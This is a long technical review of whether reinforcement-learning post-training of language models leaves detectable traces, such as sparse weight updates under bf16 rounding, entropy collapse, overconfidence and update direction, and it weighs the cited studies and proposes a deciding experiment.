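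The learning rate sets the size of a step quite directly under Adam, the optimiser in almost universal use for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by

step ≈ learning rate × m / √v

When gradients are steady, m/√v is close to 1 whatever their size, because multiplying every gradient by 100 also multiplies both m and √v by 100. So a weak training signal does not in itself produce small steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that no step can exceed ten times the learning rate under Adam's default settings, or about 1.4 times under the settings common for large models.

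Near 0.02, adjacent bf16 values are about 0.000122 apart, so a weight of 0.02 must move by 0.000061 before its stored value changes. At an RL learning rate of 0.000003, that takes 21 typical steps, all in the same direction. (The rule of thumb, slightly too strict here, gives about 26.) At 0.00002, the SFT learning rate for Eurus 2, the stored value changes on the fourth step.

The effect of the first 20 small steps depends on the training software. If the trainer holds its weights only in bf16, each step is lost to rounding and the weight never changes. Trainers normally also keep a 32-bit master copy, where the steps add up, and round that copy to bf16 whenever the model runs. The bf16 weight then changes on step 21.

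But steps rarely all move a weight in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to move it up or down, the typical net movement after 1,000 steps would be only about 32 steps' worth, the square root of 1,000. After those steps, a weight of 0.02 would have about a 95 per cent chance of keeping its stored value at a learning rate of 0.000001, and about a 15 per cent chance at 0.00001. A tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore produce, on its own, a contrast about as large as the published one between RL and SFT. The direction of real gradients isn't purely random, however, and a steady push in one direction would change the stored value much sooner.

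The number format also affects which learning rate works best. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied how many of a model's layer blocks were trainable. With a 32-bit master copy, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the number of trainable blocks. With direct bf16 updates, it was inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so going from one block to 16 would cut the best rate fourfold instead of sixteenfold. The paper's explanation is that bf16 suppresses small steps, so training needs larger ones to have any effect. This makes it hard to treat format and step size as separate causes.

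### Dense updates behind sparse weights

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on maths problems, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99 per cent of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99 per cent of the stored weights did not change because the updates were lost to rounding. At that learning rate, a typical step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 95 to 98 per cent of the weights in these models are larger. Most of the effect can therefore be predicted from weight sizes and the learning rate, without considering what the model is learning.

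Raising the learning rate lowered the sparsity, as it should if step size explains the pattern. The test covered only a narrow range, because RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. The warm-up period, when the rate rose from zero to its full value over 20 steps, provided a better check. The share of unchanged weights started near 100 per cent, fell to about 98 per cent just as the rate reached its maximum, and then recovered to between 99 and 99.5 per cent. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's two running averages stabilising.

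These figures are for single steps, so they aren't comparable with the 36 to 92 per cent that Zhu and colleagues measured over whole runs. If each of 400 steps changed a random 1 per cent of the weights, chosen anew each time, fewer than 2 per cent would remain unchanged. Far more weights are unchanged in finished RL models, so many of the same weights must change repeatedly, or change and then change back.

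Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, observed the repetition in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. By the tenth update, about three-quarters of the changed positions in a typical matrix had already changed at least once. They describe a persistent "hot" set of weights. Rounding could explain at least part of this repetition. The gaps between representable values are narrower for small weights, so these weights cross them often. A master weight near a rounding boundary can also flip its stored value back and forth with little net movement.

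The same study shows how much the count of changed weights depends on the number format. During one GRPO run, an average update changed 99.5 per cent of the weights in the 32-bit master copy. When the weights were rounded to FP16, which has 16 bits like bf16 but uses ten of them for digits, 2.4 per cent had changed. The share was 0.61 per cent in bf16 and 0.07 per cent in the 8-bit format FP8. The bf16 share was nearly the same for five kinds of RL, including one for agent tasks, and stayed below about 2 per cent for models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. A verifier would therefore see far fewer changes between two checkpoints in FP8 than in FP16. Hu and colleagues accept the three-gate theory as the explanation, but these measurements test only its last gate, precision.

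Training without rounding is another way to test its role. In *RL's Razor*, a study of why RL makes models forget less than SFT does, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit arithmetic. The models performed identically, and the sparsity disappeared. The paper reports this in a few sentences without figures, but the result agrees with the near-total change that Hu and colleagues found in the 32-bit copy. *RL's Razor* also reports full-rank updates from every training method, so rank can't be used to tell RL from SFT.

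Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how far the weights moved instead of how many changed. After 200 RL steps on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, no weight had moved by as much as 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Verma concludes that RL makes tiny shifts spread diffusely across the weights, with no distinct subnetwork at this threshold.

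The small step size almost guarantees Verma's result. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 200 typical steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.0002, which is 1 per cent of 0.02, a plausible spread for the weights of such a model. Any method with the same learning rate and number of steps would probably pass the same test. The result is also consistent with the counts of changed weights, because a weight near 0.02 can move to the next bf16 value, 0.00012 away, without reaching Verma's threshold.

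Verma's LoRA run also shows a weakness in using changes to the output layer to tell RL from SFT. Wu and colleagues found that SFT usually changes this layer and RL rarely does. But Verma's run left the layer unchanged because the LoRA add-on did not cover it, and SFT with a similar add-on would leave it unchanged too.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

Mukherjee and colleagues attributed sparsity mainly to training on familiar text, such as the model's own. On-policy distillation can test this idea because it keeps the self-generated text but replaces the reward with a teacher's probabilities. If self-generated text caused the sparsity, distillation should leave about as many weights unchanged as RL does.

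In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, it instead changed about twice as many weights as RL. Their other distilled models, which had different teachers, student sizes and subjects, all left between 48.6 and 57.1 per cent unchanged. Self-generated text was evidently not enough to produce RL's sparsity. Shen and colleagues point to the training signal. RL applies one score to every token in a rollout, whereas the teacher gives each token its own correction. (The order isn't fixed, since Yu and colleagues' distilled copy of DeepScaleR was slightly sparser than DeepScaleR itself.)

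Shen and colleagues also followed the shape of each update during training, using its stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

An update in which one pattern dominates has a stable rank near 1, even if hundreds of faint patterns give it full ordinary rank. The stable rank stayed in a narrow, low band under distillation, rose under SFT and fell under RL. The distillation runs followed the same course with off-policy rollouts, but mixing in the RL objective changed that course. This supports the case for a signature, because it ties the course of the update more to the training signal than to who or what wrote the text.

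Piskorz and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched experiment. They trained students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to imitate larger teachers from the same family on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied which model generated the text (student or teacher), the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and held the other optimisation settings fixed. The main experiments used Llama students, with runs of 150 steps repeated over three random seeds.

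At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85.3 and 89.6 per cent of weights stayed within 0.000001 of their starting values. At 0.00005, between 51.9 and 60.0 per cent did. On one arithmetic task, sparsity fell roughly linearly as the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00006. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text mattered much less, and teacher-written text gave updates at least as sparse as student-written text in every matched pair. Even text that exaggerated the teacher's preferences, by favouring tokens that were likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student, barely changed sparsity.

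In one variant, which is almost SFT, the teacher writes the text, and at each position the student raises the probability of a token drawn from the teacher's predictions. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same loss as SFT on the teacher's output. The learning rate was the main influence on sparsity in this variant too, so a developer can evidently train a model to imitate another model's text and still leave most of the trained model's weights unchanged.

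However, the experiment did not train any models with a reward, and even its lowest learning rate is ten times a common RL rate. Longer training, for 1,000 steps on maths, gave the same pattern, with 92 to 93 per cent of weights unchanged at the lower rate and 63 to 70 per cent at the higher one, though each condition was run only once. The teachers also came from the students' own model families, so their text was probably more familiar to the students than human writing would have been. The experiment therefore does not rule out Mukherjee and colleagues' claim about unfamiliar text.

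Old rollouts have little effect on how many weights change, either. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained a model on text from versions of itself up to 31 steps out of date, more than 98.5 per cent of its stored weights stayed the same at each step.

Self-generated text may matter more for what the model outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions: GRPO, a simpler RL method that learns only from correct answers, SFT, and a preference method that uses fixed pairs. The two RL methods, which trained on fresh samples from the model, matched the accuracy of the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Because the simpler RL method doesn't penalize wrong answers, the researchers concluded that the sampling was responsible.

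For example, suppose a model gives four possible answers with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and a checker accepts the first and third. Keeping only accepted samples raises the probabilities of those two to 67 and 33 per cent. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is about 0.51, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that always passes the checker can be closer to the old one. SFT on a demonstration that used the third answer would push the model towards giving that answer every time, at which point the divergence would be about 1.61.

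But even this trait comes from the data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues' results point to the learning rate instead. Scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whoever had written the text. The two studies may not directly conflict, because Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT used fixed outside answers, while Piskorz and colleagues' student models always learned from a related teacher's probabilities.

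### What small steps leave unexplained

Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding can't explain where the changes occur. When training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, small updates in a consistent direction add up until they show in bf16. A weight that looks unchanged after a thousand steps is therefore one that training did not push steadily in either direction. They argue that the geometry of the pretrained model determines which weights get a steady push.

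The reply works against the simple claim that rounding destroys small updates, but it is weaker against the claim that rounding, small steps and noise act together, because that combination also favours changes to small weights. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, 73.5 per cent of the changes under RL fell on the smallest 30 per cent of weights, compared with 53.6 per cent under distillation and 31.9 per cent under SFT. We would expect the same order if the three methods differed only in how far they moved the weights.

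Two runs from one base model start with the same small weights, which explains some of the overlap between their changes. To isolate any effect of geometry, a researcher would have to check whether the overlap persists among weights of the same size. Zhu and colleagues found stripes of changes along particular rows and columns, which suggests that some overlap would persist, unless small weights cluster in those same rows and columns.

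The learning rates that Piskorz and colleagues collected pose a harder problem for the rival view, because learning rate alone does not correctly rank even these checkpoints by the share of weights that stayed the same. The SFT stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a peak rate of only 0.000002, below the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs, yet at most 15 per cent of its weights stayed the same. A Mistral model trained with ORPO, a preference method, had a rate four times Tülu's, yet at least 68 per cent of its weights stayed the same.

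Run length could explain the discrepancy. Under the coin-flip model, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26,000 steps at Tülu's rate before its chance of looking unchanged fell to 15 per cent. If the run was much shorter, successive steps must have gone in the same direction more often than the model assumes. This seems plausible for SFT, where thousands of demonstrations in one style would keep pushing some weights the same way. A pass-or-fail reward gives a much noisier signal, so more of its steps would cancel.

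*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports a difference between SFT and RL that also looks too large for learning rate alone to explain. The average size of a matrix's update was about 7.4 under SFT and 0.03 under RL, a ratio of nearly 250. A tenfold difference in learning rate would normally account for a factor of ten, so longer training, more consistent steps or both would have to explain the remaining factor of about 25. SFT updates for different tasks were also strongly aligned, sometimes in opposite directions, while RL updates for different tasks were nearly at right angles.

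Most of this evidence fits a middle position, in which learning rate, run length and number format determine how much movement it takes to change a stored weight, and the training signal affects how much of that movement cancels out. RL would then leave a real but faint trace, and any other noisy training method with small steps could leave a very similar one.

### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

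The deciding experiment would start SFT and RL from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. It would need at least three arms: GRPO, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and SFT on correct answers from another source. Researchers would repeat each arm at several learning rates, including 0.000001, and with several random seeds. They would save the 32-bit master weights to measure each update before rounding, then round it to any format. They would compare runs whose total updates were the same size, because otherwise the method that moved the weights further would look denser for that reason alone.

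If small steps and rounding fully explain the pattern, SFT should change as few weights as GRPO does at the same learning rate, and in the same kinds of places, whether it trains on the model's own answers or on outside ones. If the source of the training text matters, SFT should resemble GRPO only when it trains on the model's own answers. A signature specific to RL would have to distinguish GRPO from both kinds of SFT, and by more than the difference between two runs of the same method with different seeds.

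Some of the necessary runs already exist. For *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with both SFT and RL, using 32-bit master weights throughout. The learning rates were similar, at 0.000001 for the ordinary GRPO runs and 0.000001 to 0.000003 for the ordinary SFT runs. However, the tasks and batch sizes differed, and the paper analyses weight geometry only for the RL runs. Under the coin-flip model, a weight of 0.02 should have a 69 to 99.8 per cent chance of keeping its stored value after 400 steps, depending on the learning rate. Someone could check this against the SFT checkpoints. A result near the 6 to 15 per cent found in the published SFT models would be strong evidence against the idea that small steps are enough to explain the pattern.

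Lu and colleagues' main finding shows that the count could mean little if a developer wanted to control it. They trained models only by choosing which weights to set to zero. At the largest scale they tested, zeroing fewer than 0.05 per cent of the weights matched ordinary training for RL, SFT and on-policy distillation. An SFT model made this way would have an update sparsity above 99.9 per cent, higher than that of any RL-trained model in the published comparisons.

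## The case that RL shows in outputs: entropy and calibration

Evidence of RL in a model's outputs would be more widely useful than evidence in its weights, because the weights of most leading commercial models are not public. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward gives credit for right answers but no extra credit for appropriate doubt. Training on it should therefore make a model more certain of its next token and overconfident in its answers. The first effect should show in token probabilities, and asking the model how confident it is can be enough to check for the second.

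### Entropy and why rewards lower it

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If those tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −[ p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + … ]

If only four tokens are possible and each has a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Researchers usually report the average entropy over all the tokens in many responses.

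Rewards tend to lower this average. The reason lies in the ideal probabilities for RL with a KL penalty, which in symbols are

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the total to 1. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, one right and one wrong, the ideal split at β = 1 was 73–27, which lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58. With β = 0.1 the right response gets more than 99.99 per cent, and the entropy is about 0.0005. Many developers now drop the KL penalty altogether, which removes even this limit.

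The formula doesn't always lower entropy. If the starting model gave the right response a probability of 10 per cent, the ideal at β = 1 would be 23 per cent, and entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.54. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of all right responses by the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and state that, without a term that protects entropy, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a solution exists, since any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward. The narrowing has to come from how training proceeds. Under the plainest RL algorithm, the average push on a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is

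push = learning rate × probability of the token × advantage of the token

Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent. They have the same advantage, but the first is reinforced three times as much because the model samples it three times as often. Over many steps, the gap between their probabilities widens, even though the answers are equally good.

### A law linking reward to entropy

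In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this narrowing in every model they trained. They ran RL on 11 pretrained models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using maths and coding problems and no KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start and then drifted towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

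The two curves matched so well that Cui and colleagues fitted a simple law:

R = b − a · exp(H)

Here R is the score on held-out problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Because exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, the law implies that the score rises by a points each time that number falls by one. For example, if a were 10 and b were 60, a model with an entropy of 1 would score about 33, and one with an entropy of 0.2 would score about 48. The maximum score, at zero entropy, would be 50.

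The law predicted well within these experiments. Fitted to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, it forecast scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 1 percentage point. Three RL algorithms gave the same curve on one model. If the law held everywhere, a verifier who knew a and b could infer a model's progress through RL from its entropy. Even then, entropy would soon stop being informative, because 94 per cent of its fall had happened by step 800 and it barely changed over the remaining 1,600 steps. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since researchers using other models or off-policy data had seen different patterns.

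Their explanation for the collapse is that entropy falls when the tokens that a model already favours are also the ones with high advantages. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived a more exact estimate of the change. Across three models, its rank correlation with the actual changes in entropy was 0.61 to 0.72, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the earlier estimate. Their analysis gives four cases:

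| | Token was already likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Likely tokens make up most of any sampled text, so the effects in the left-hand column dominate. Training only on tokens with positive advantages should therefore collapse entropy, and training only on those with negative advantages should keep it high. Hao and colleagues confirmed both predictions experimentally.

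### High entropy after RL

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, then showed how much the outcome depends on the training setup. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model many times on the same kind of problems, varying details of GRPO. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy | Maths score |
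|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 0.37 | 20.4 |
| Positive and zero advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| GRPO, entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0 |
| Negative and zero advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7 |

The runs on positive and on negative advantages reached almost the same score, but their final entropies differ by a factor of 60, so the law that Cui and colleagues fitted can't describe both with one pair of constants. The law seems to describe only RL without entropy control. Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and scores on seven benchmarks. It ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test, and was weak on most of the others.

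Clip-higher, which left entropy above its starting value, is a small change to the algorithm. GRPO and PPO normally stop pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20 per cent since the model generated the rollout. A token at 1 per cent reaches this cap at 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can never reach its cap of 108 per cent. The cap therefore mainly holds back rare tokens with positive advantages, and reinforcing those tokens raises entropy. Clip-higher raises the cap from 20 to 28 per cent and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events early in training and confirmed that they fell mostly on low-probability tokens.

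Developers have good reason to do this, because a model that always tries the same approach stops finding better ones. Cui and colleagues proposed two further methods, which restrain the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library that both Cui's and Jin's groups used, includes instructions for these methods and reports average gains over ordinary GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. A verifier should therefore expect some heavily RL-trained models to have normal or high entropy, even if nobody tried to hide the training.

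Low entropy isn't proof of RL either. *PEAR* (2025) describes earlier work that lowered token entropy directly by fine-tuning, without RL. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used RL with low entropy as the only reward and no answer checker, so an entropy collapse doesn't show that a model learned from verified answers. Jin and colleagues found that narrower training sets generally gave lower entropy, and that about 600 problems could produce roughly the same scores as 17,000. Low entropy could therefore come from a small, repetitive RL run rather than a large one.

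Sampling settings also make detection harder for a verifier who has only text. Services usually apply a temperature, a number that divides every logit before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes the text more predictable without changing the model's weights.

### The few tokens that change

An average over all tokens may also hide the most informative part of the evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after RLVR one position at a time. The team took responses that the RL-trained model had written, ran both models on the same text, and measured how far apart their next-token probabilities were. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

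JS = ½ KL(π₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(π ‖ M), where M is the average of the two distributions

The result is always between 0 and 0.69. A shift from 50–50 to 90–10 gives about 0.10, which is also the team's threshold for a large change.

On a set of competition maths problems, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with ordinary GRPO showed almost no difference at more than 98 per cent of positions. A version trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant that uses clip-higher and no KL penalty, showed almost no difference at more than 83 per cent. Changes were largest on average near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose a little again near the end.

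The positions that did change strongly affected accuracy. Replacing a small share of the pretrained model's token choices with the RL-trained model's choices during generation gradually raised accuracy to the RL-trained model's level. Swapping a similarly small share of the pretrained model's choices into the RL-trained model's text removed the gain. At most of these positions, RL had shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the pretrained model.

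SFT on the same pretrained model changed many more positions, spread throughout the response. It also left entropy well below the pretrained model's, which is further evidence that low entropy doesn't separate RL from imitation. The sparse pattern looks more promising, and it doesn't depend on how a computer rounds weights. But it varies a lot with training settings, since one RL recipe changed under 2 per cent of positions and the other up to 17 per cent. SFT with small steps or on familiar text might also change few positions. The comparison also needs token probabilities from the starting checkpoint, so a verifier can't make it for a closed model if the developer never released that checkpoint.

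### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

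Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95 per cent confidence, of which 70 per cent are correct, and 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence, of which 55 per cent are correct. Then

ECE = 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17

This model is overconfident in both bins. When a model is overconfident in every bin, accuracy plus ECE equals average confidence (here 0.64 + 0.17 = 0.81), which will help interpret some conflicting results below.

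Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that a model can score perfectly by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The model in the example could reach an ECE of zero by stating 64 per cent confidence every time, but users could not tell from this which answers to trust. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises that strategy.

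Confidence can also mean either the probability of the answer's tokens or a figure the model outputs when prompted for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that one can be well calibrated while the other is not, so a verifier has to compare measurements of the same kind. Stated confidence is easier to test because it requires only text and questions with known answers.

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model no incentive to be well calibrated, either in the probabilities it assigns to answers or in the confidence it states. Suppose answer A has a 70 per cent chance of being right and answer B has a 30 per cent chance. Always answering A maximizes the expected reward. If training succeeds, the model's probability of answering A approaches 100 per cent while its accuracy stays at 70 per cent, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.30. The model's stated confidence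 does not affect the reward.

### Evidence that post-training causes overconfidence

The idea that post-training harms calibration goes back to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, pretrained models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF worsened their calibration even when accuracy improved. That result predates RLVR, and developers have not kept reporting calibration. The two researchers checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. A verifier would have to measure calibration independently, usually without the pretrained model for comparison.

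Preference-trained models are often overconfident too. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 in three DPO-trained models, on questions from the same domain it used to recalibrate them. It compared each model only with recalibrated versions of itself, so the figures don't show how much of the error DPO caused. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notable overconfidence in a similar group of models and describes one of them, Vicuna, as an RLHF model. But Vicuna's developers trained it by SFT on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore shows the supposed marker of RL without having had RL itself, though it may have learned overconfidence from ChatGPT, which was trained with RL.

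For RLVR, the most direct evidence comes from tracking confidence during training. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made a model assign higher probability to both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. Lowering entropy made this worse, and keeping it higher helped. Entropy collapse and overconfidence are therefore not independent evidence, so a verifier who finds both shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios.

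Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT directly. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each of commonsense questions or content moderation, and took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | ECE before | ECE after SFT | ECE after GRPO |
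|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (trained on) | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| Other science questions | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Content moderation (trained on) | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| Other safety prompts | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 |

In all 12 comparisons across the three model sizes, ECE is lowest after SFT, higher after GRPO and highest in the starting model. So GRPO reduced the error here, although the models remained extremely overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to better accuracy, and their figures support this. On the first test, accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, was about 97 per cent before GRPO and 99 per cent afterwards, so confidence didn't fall.

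This contrast with SFT looks useful for detection, but the two methods also differed in what the model wrote. The SFT models learned to answer immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, the final token only copies it, so that token's probability will be close to 100 per cent however doubtful the reasoning was. SFT on worked solutions would probably have the same effect, in which case the comparison mostly separates models that reason from models that don't.

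### When the error falls

Other experiments seem to conflict on whether RLVR improves or worsens calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then asked each model for its confidence on HotpotQA and six unrelated tests. The last column below estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model was overconfident throughout.

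| Starting model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 16% → 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 95% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, other tests | 48% → 51% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61% → 63% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% |
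| Qwen3-8B, other tests | 63% → 66% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 91% → 95% |

For OLMo-2, RLVR halved the calibration error on the training task and left it unchanged elsewhere. For Qwen2.5, it reduced the error on the training task and increased it elsewhere. Implied confidence rose in all six rows, and the error fell only where accuracy rose more than confidence. A model with 16 per cent accuracy and near-certain implied confidence could reduce its error a lot just by getting more answers right.

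Two other studies fit this account. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that RLVR cut ECE by 5.2 per cent on the training task but raised it by 9.0 per cent on others, averaged over three model families. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found worse ECE and Brier scores outside the training domain. A verifier would therefore do better to measure confidence and accuracy separately, on tasks unlike the suspected training data, than to rely on ECE alone.

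But detecting a rise in confidence requires the earlier checkpoint. All the starting models in the table were already highly overconfident, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had been through post-training. Without an earlier measurement, nobody could tell a model at 95 per cent confidence from one that RLVR had pushed to 99, because ordinary differences between model families are larger than that.

Comparing finished models can even lead a verifier who treats overconfidence as a sign of RL to pick the wrong model. *VMMU* (2025) tested models on Vietnamese exam questions that include images. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained heavily with RL, had an average stated confidence of 57 per cent and an ECE of 0.18. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had 97 per cent and 0.48. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much* (2025) also found o3 well calibrated across its visual tests, and found models trained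 for visual reasoning better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to explain its calibration.

### Rewards that remove the marker

Developers can also train for good calibration directly. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

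A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it claims complete certainty, and 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 if it states 70 per cent. Damani and colleagues prove that stating the true probability always gives the highest expected reward, and that answers more likely to be right still earn more.

The new reward greatly reduced calibration error. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary RLVR, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1 per cent against 63.0). On the unrelated tests, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. For OLMo-2, ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the unrelated tests, compared with 0.38 and 0.48 under ordinary RLVR. These models had the same starting points and went through the same kind of RL as the overconfident ones, so the improvement came from the one term added to the reward.

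The form of the penalty matters: in a toy guessing game, a logarithmic penalty taught the model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Some methods that do improve calibration still reduce accuracy. The semantic-level reward cut ECE by 64 per cent on its training task but kept only about 70 per cent of RLVR's accuracy gain. Ma and colleagues avoided the trade-off by applying one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence. Their version of Qwen3-8B matched GRPO's accuracy on five maths benchmarks and reduced ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

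After RL, a developer can repair calibration with less effort by using temperature scaling. This method picks one temperature that matches token probabilities to accuracy on a set of questions with known answers, and it leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of its DPO-trained models, and that a further round of fine-tuning improved it more.

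## Whether weights and activations can separate SFT, preference training and RL

A verifier with access to a model's weights can examine its internals instead of relying on its outputs, which developers can adjust. Weight comparisons so far have mostly measured how many weights changed and by how much, and both depend heavily on learning rate and number format. The direction of an update might be a better marker. If SFT, preference training and RL moved the same model's weights in reliably different directions, a verifier could tell them apart even when their updates were the same size.

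### The direction of an update

The usual measure of shared direction is the cosine. Write two weight deltas A and B as long lists of numbers. Then

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (size of A × size of B)

where the size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point the same way, and 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. The orthogonal fraction measures how much of B remains after removing the part that lies along A:

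orthogonal fraction = (size of what remains) / (size of B) = √(1 − cosine²)

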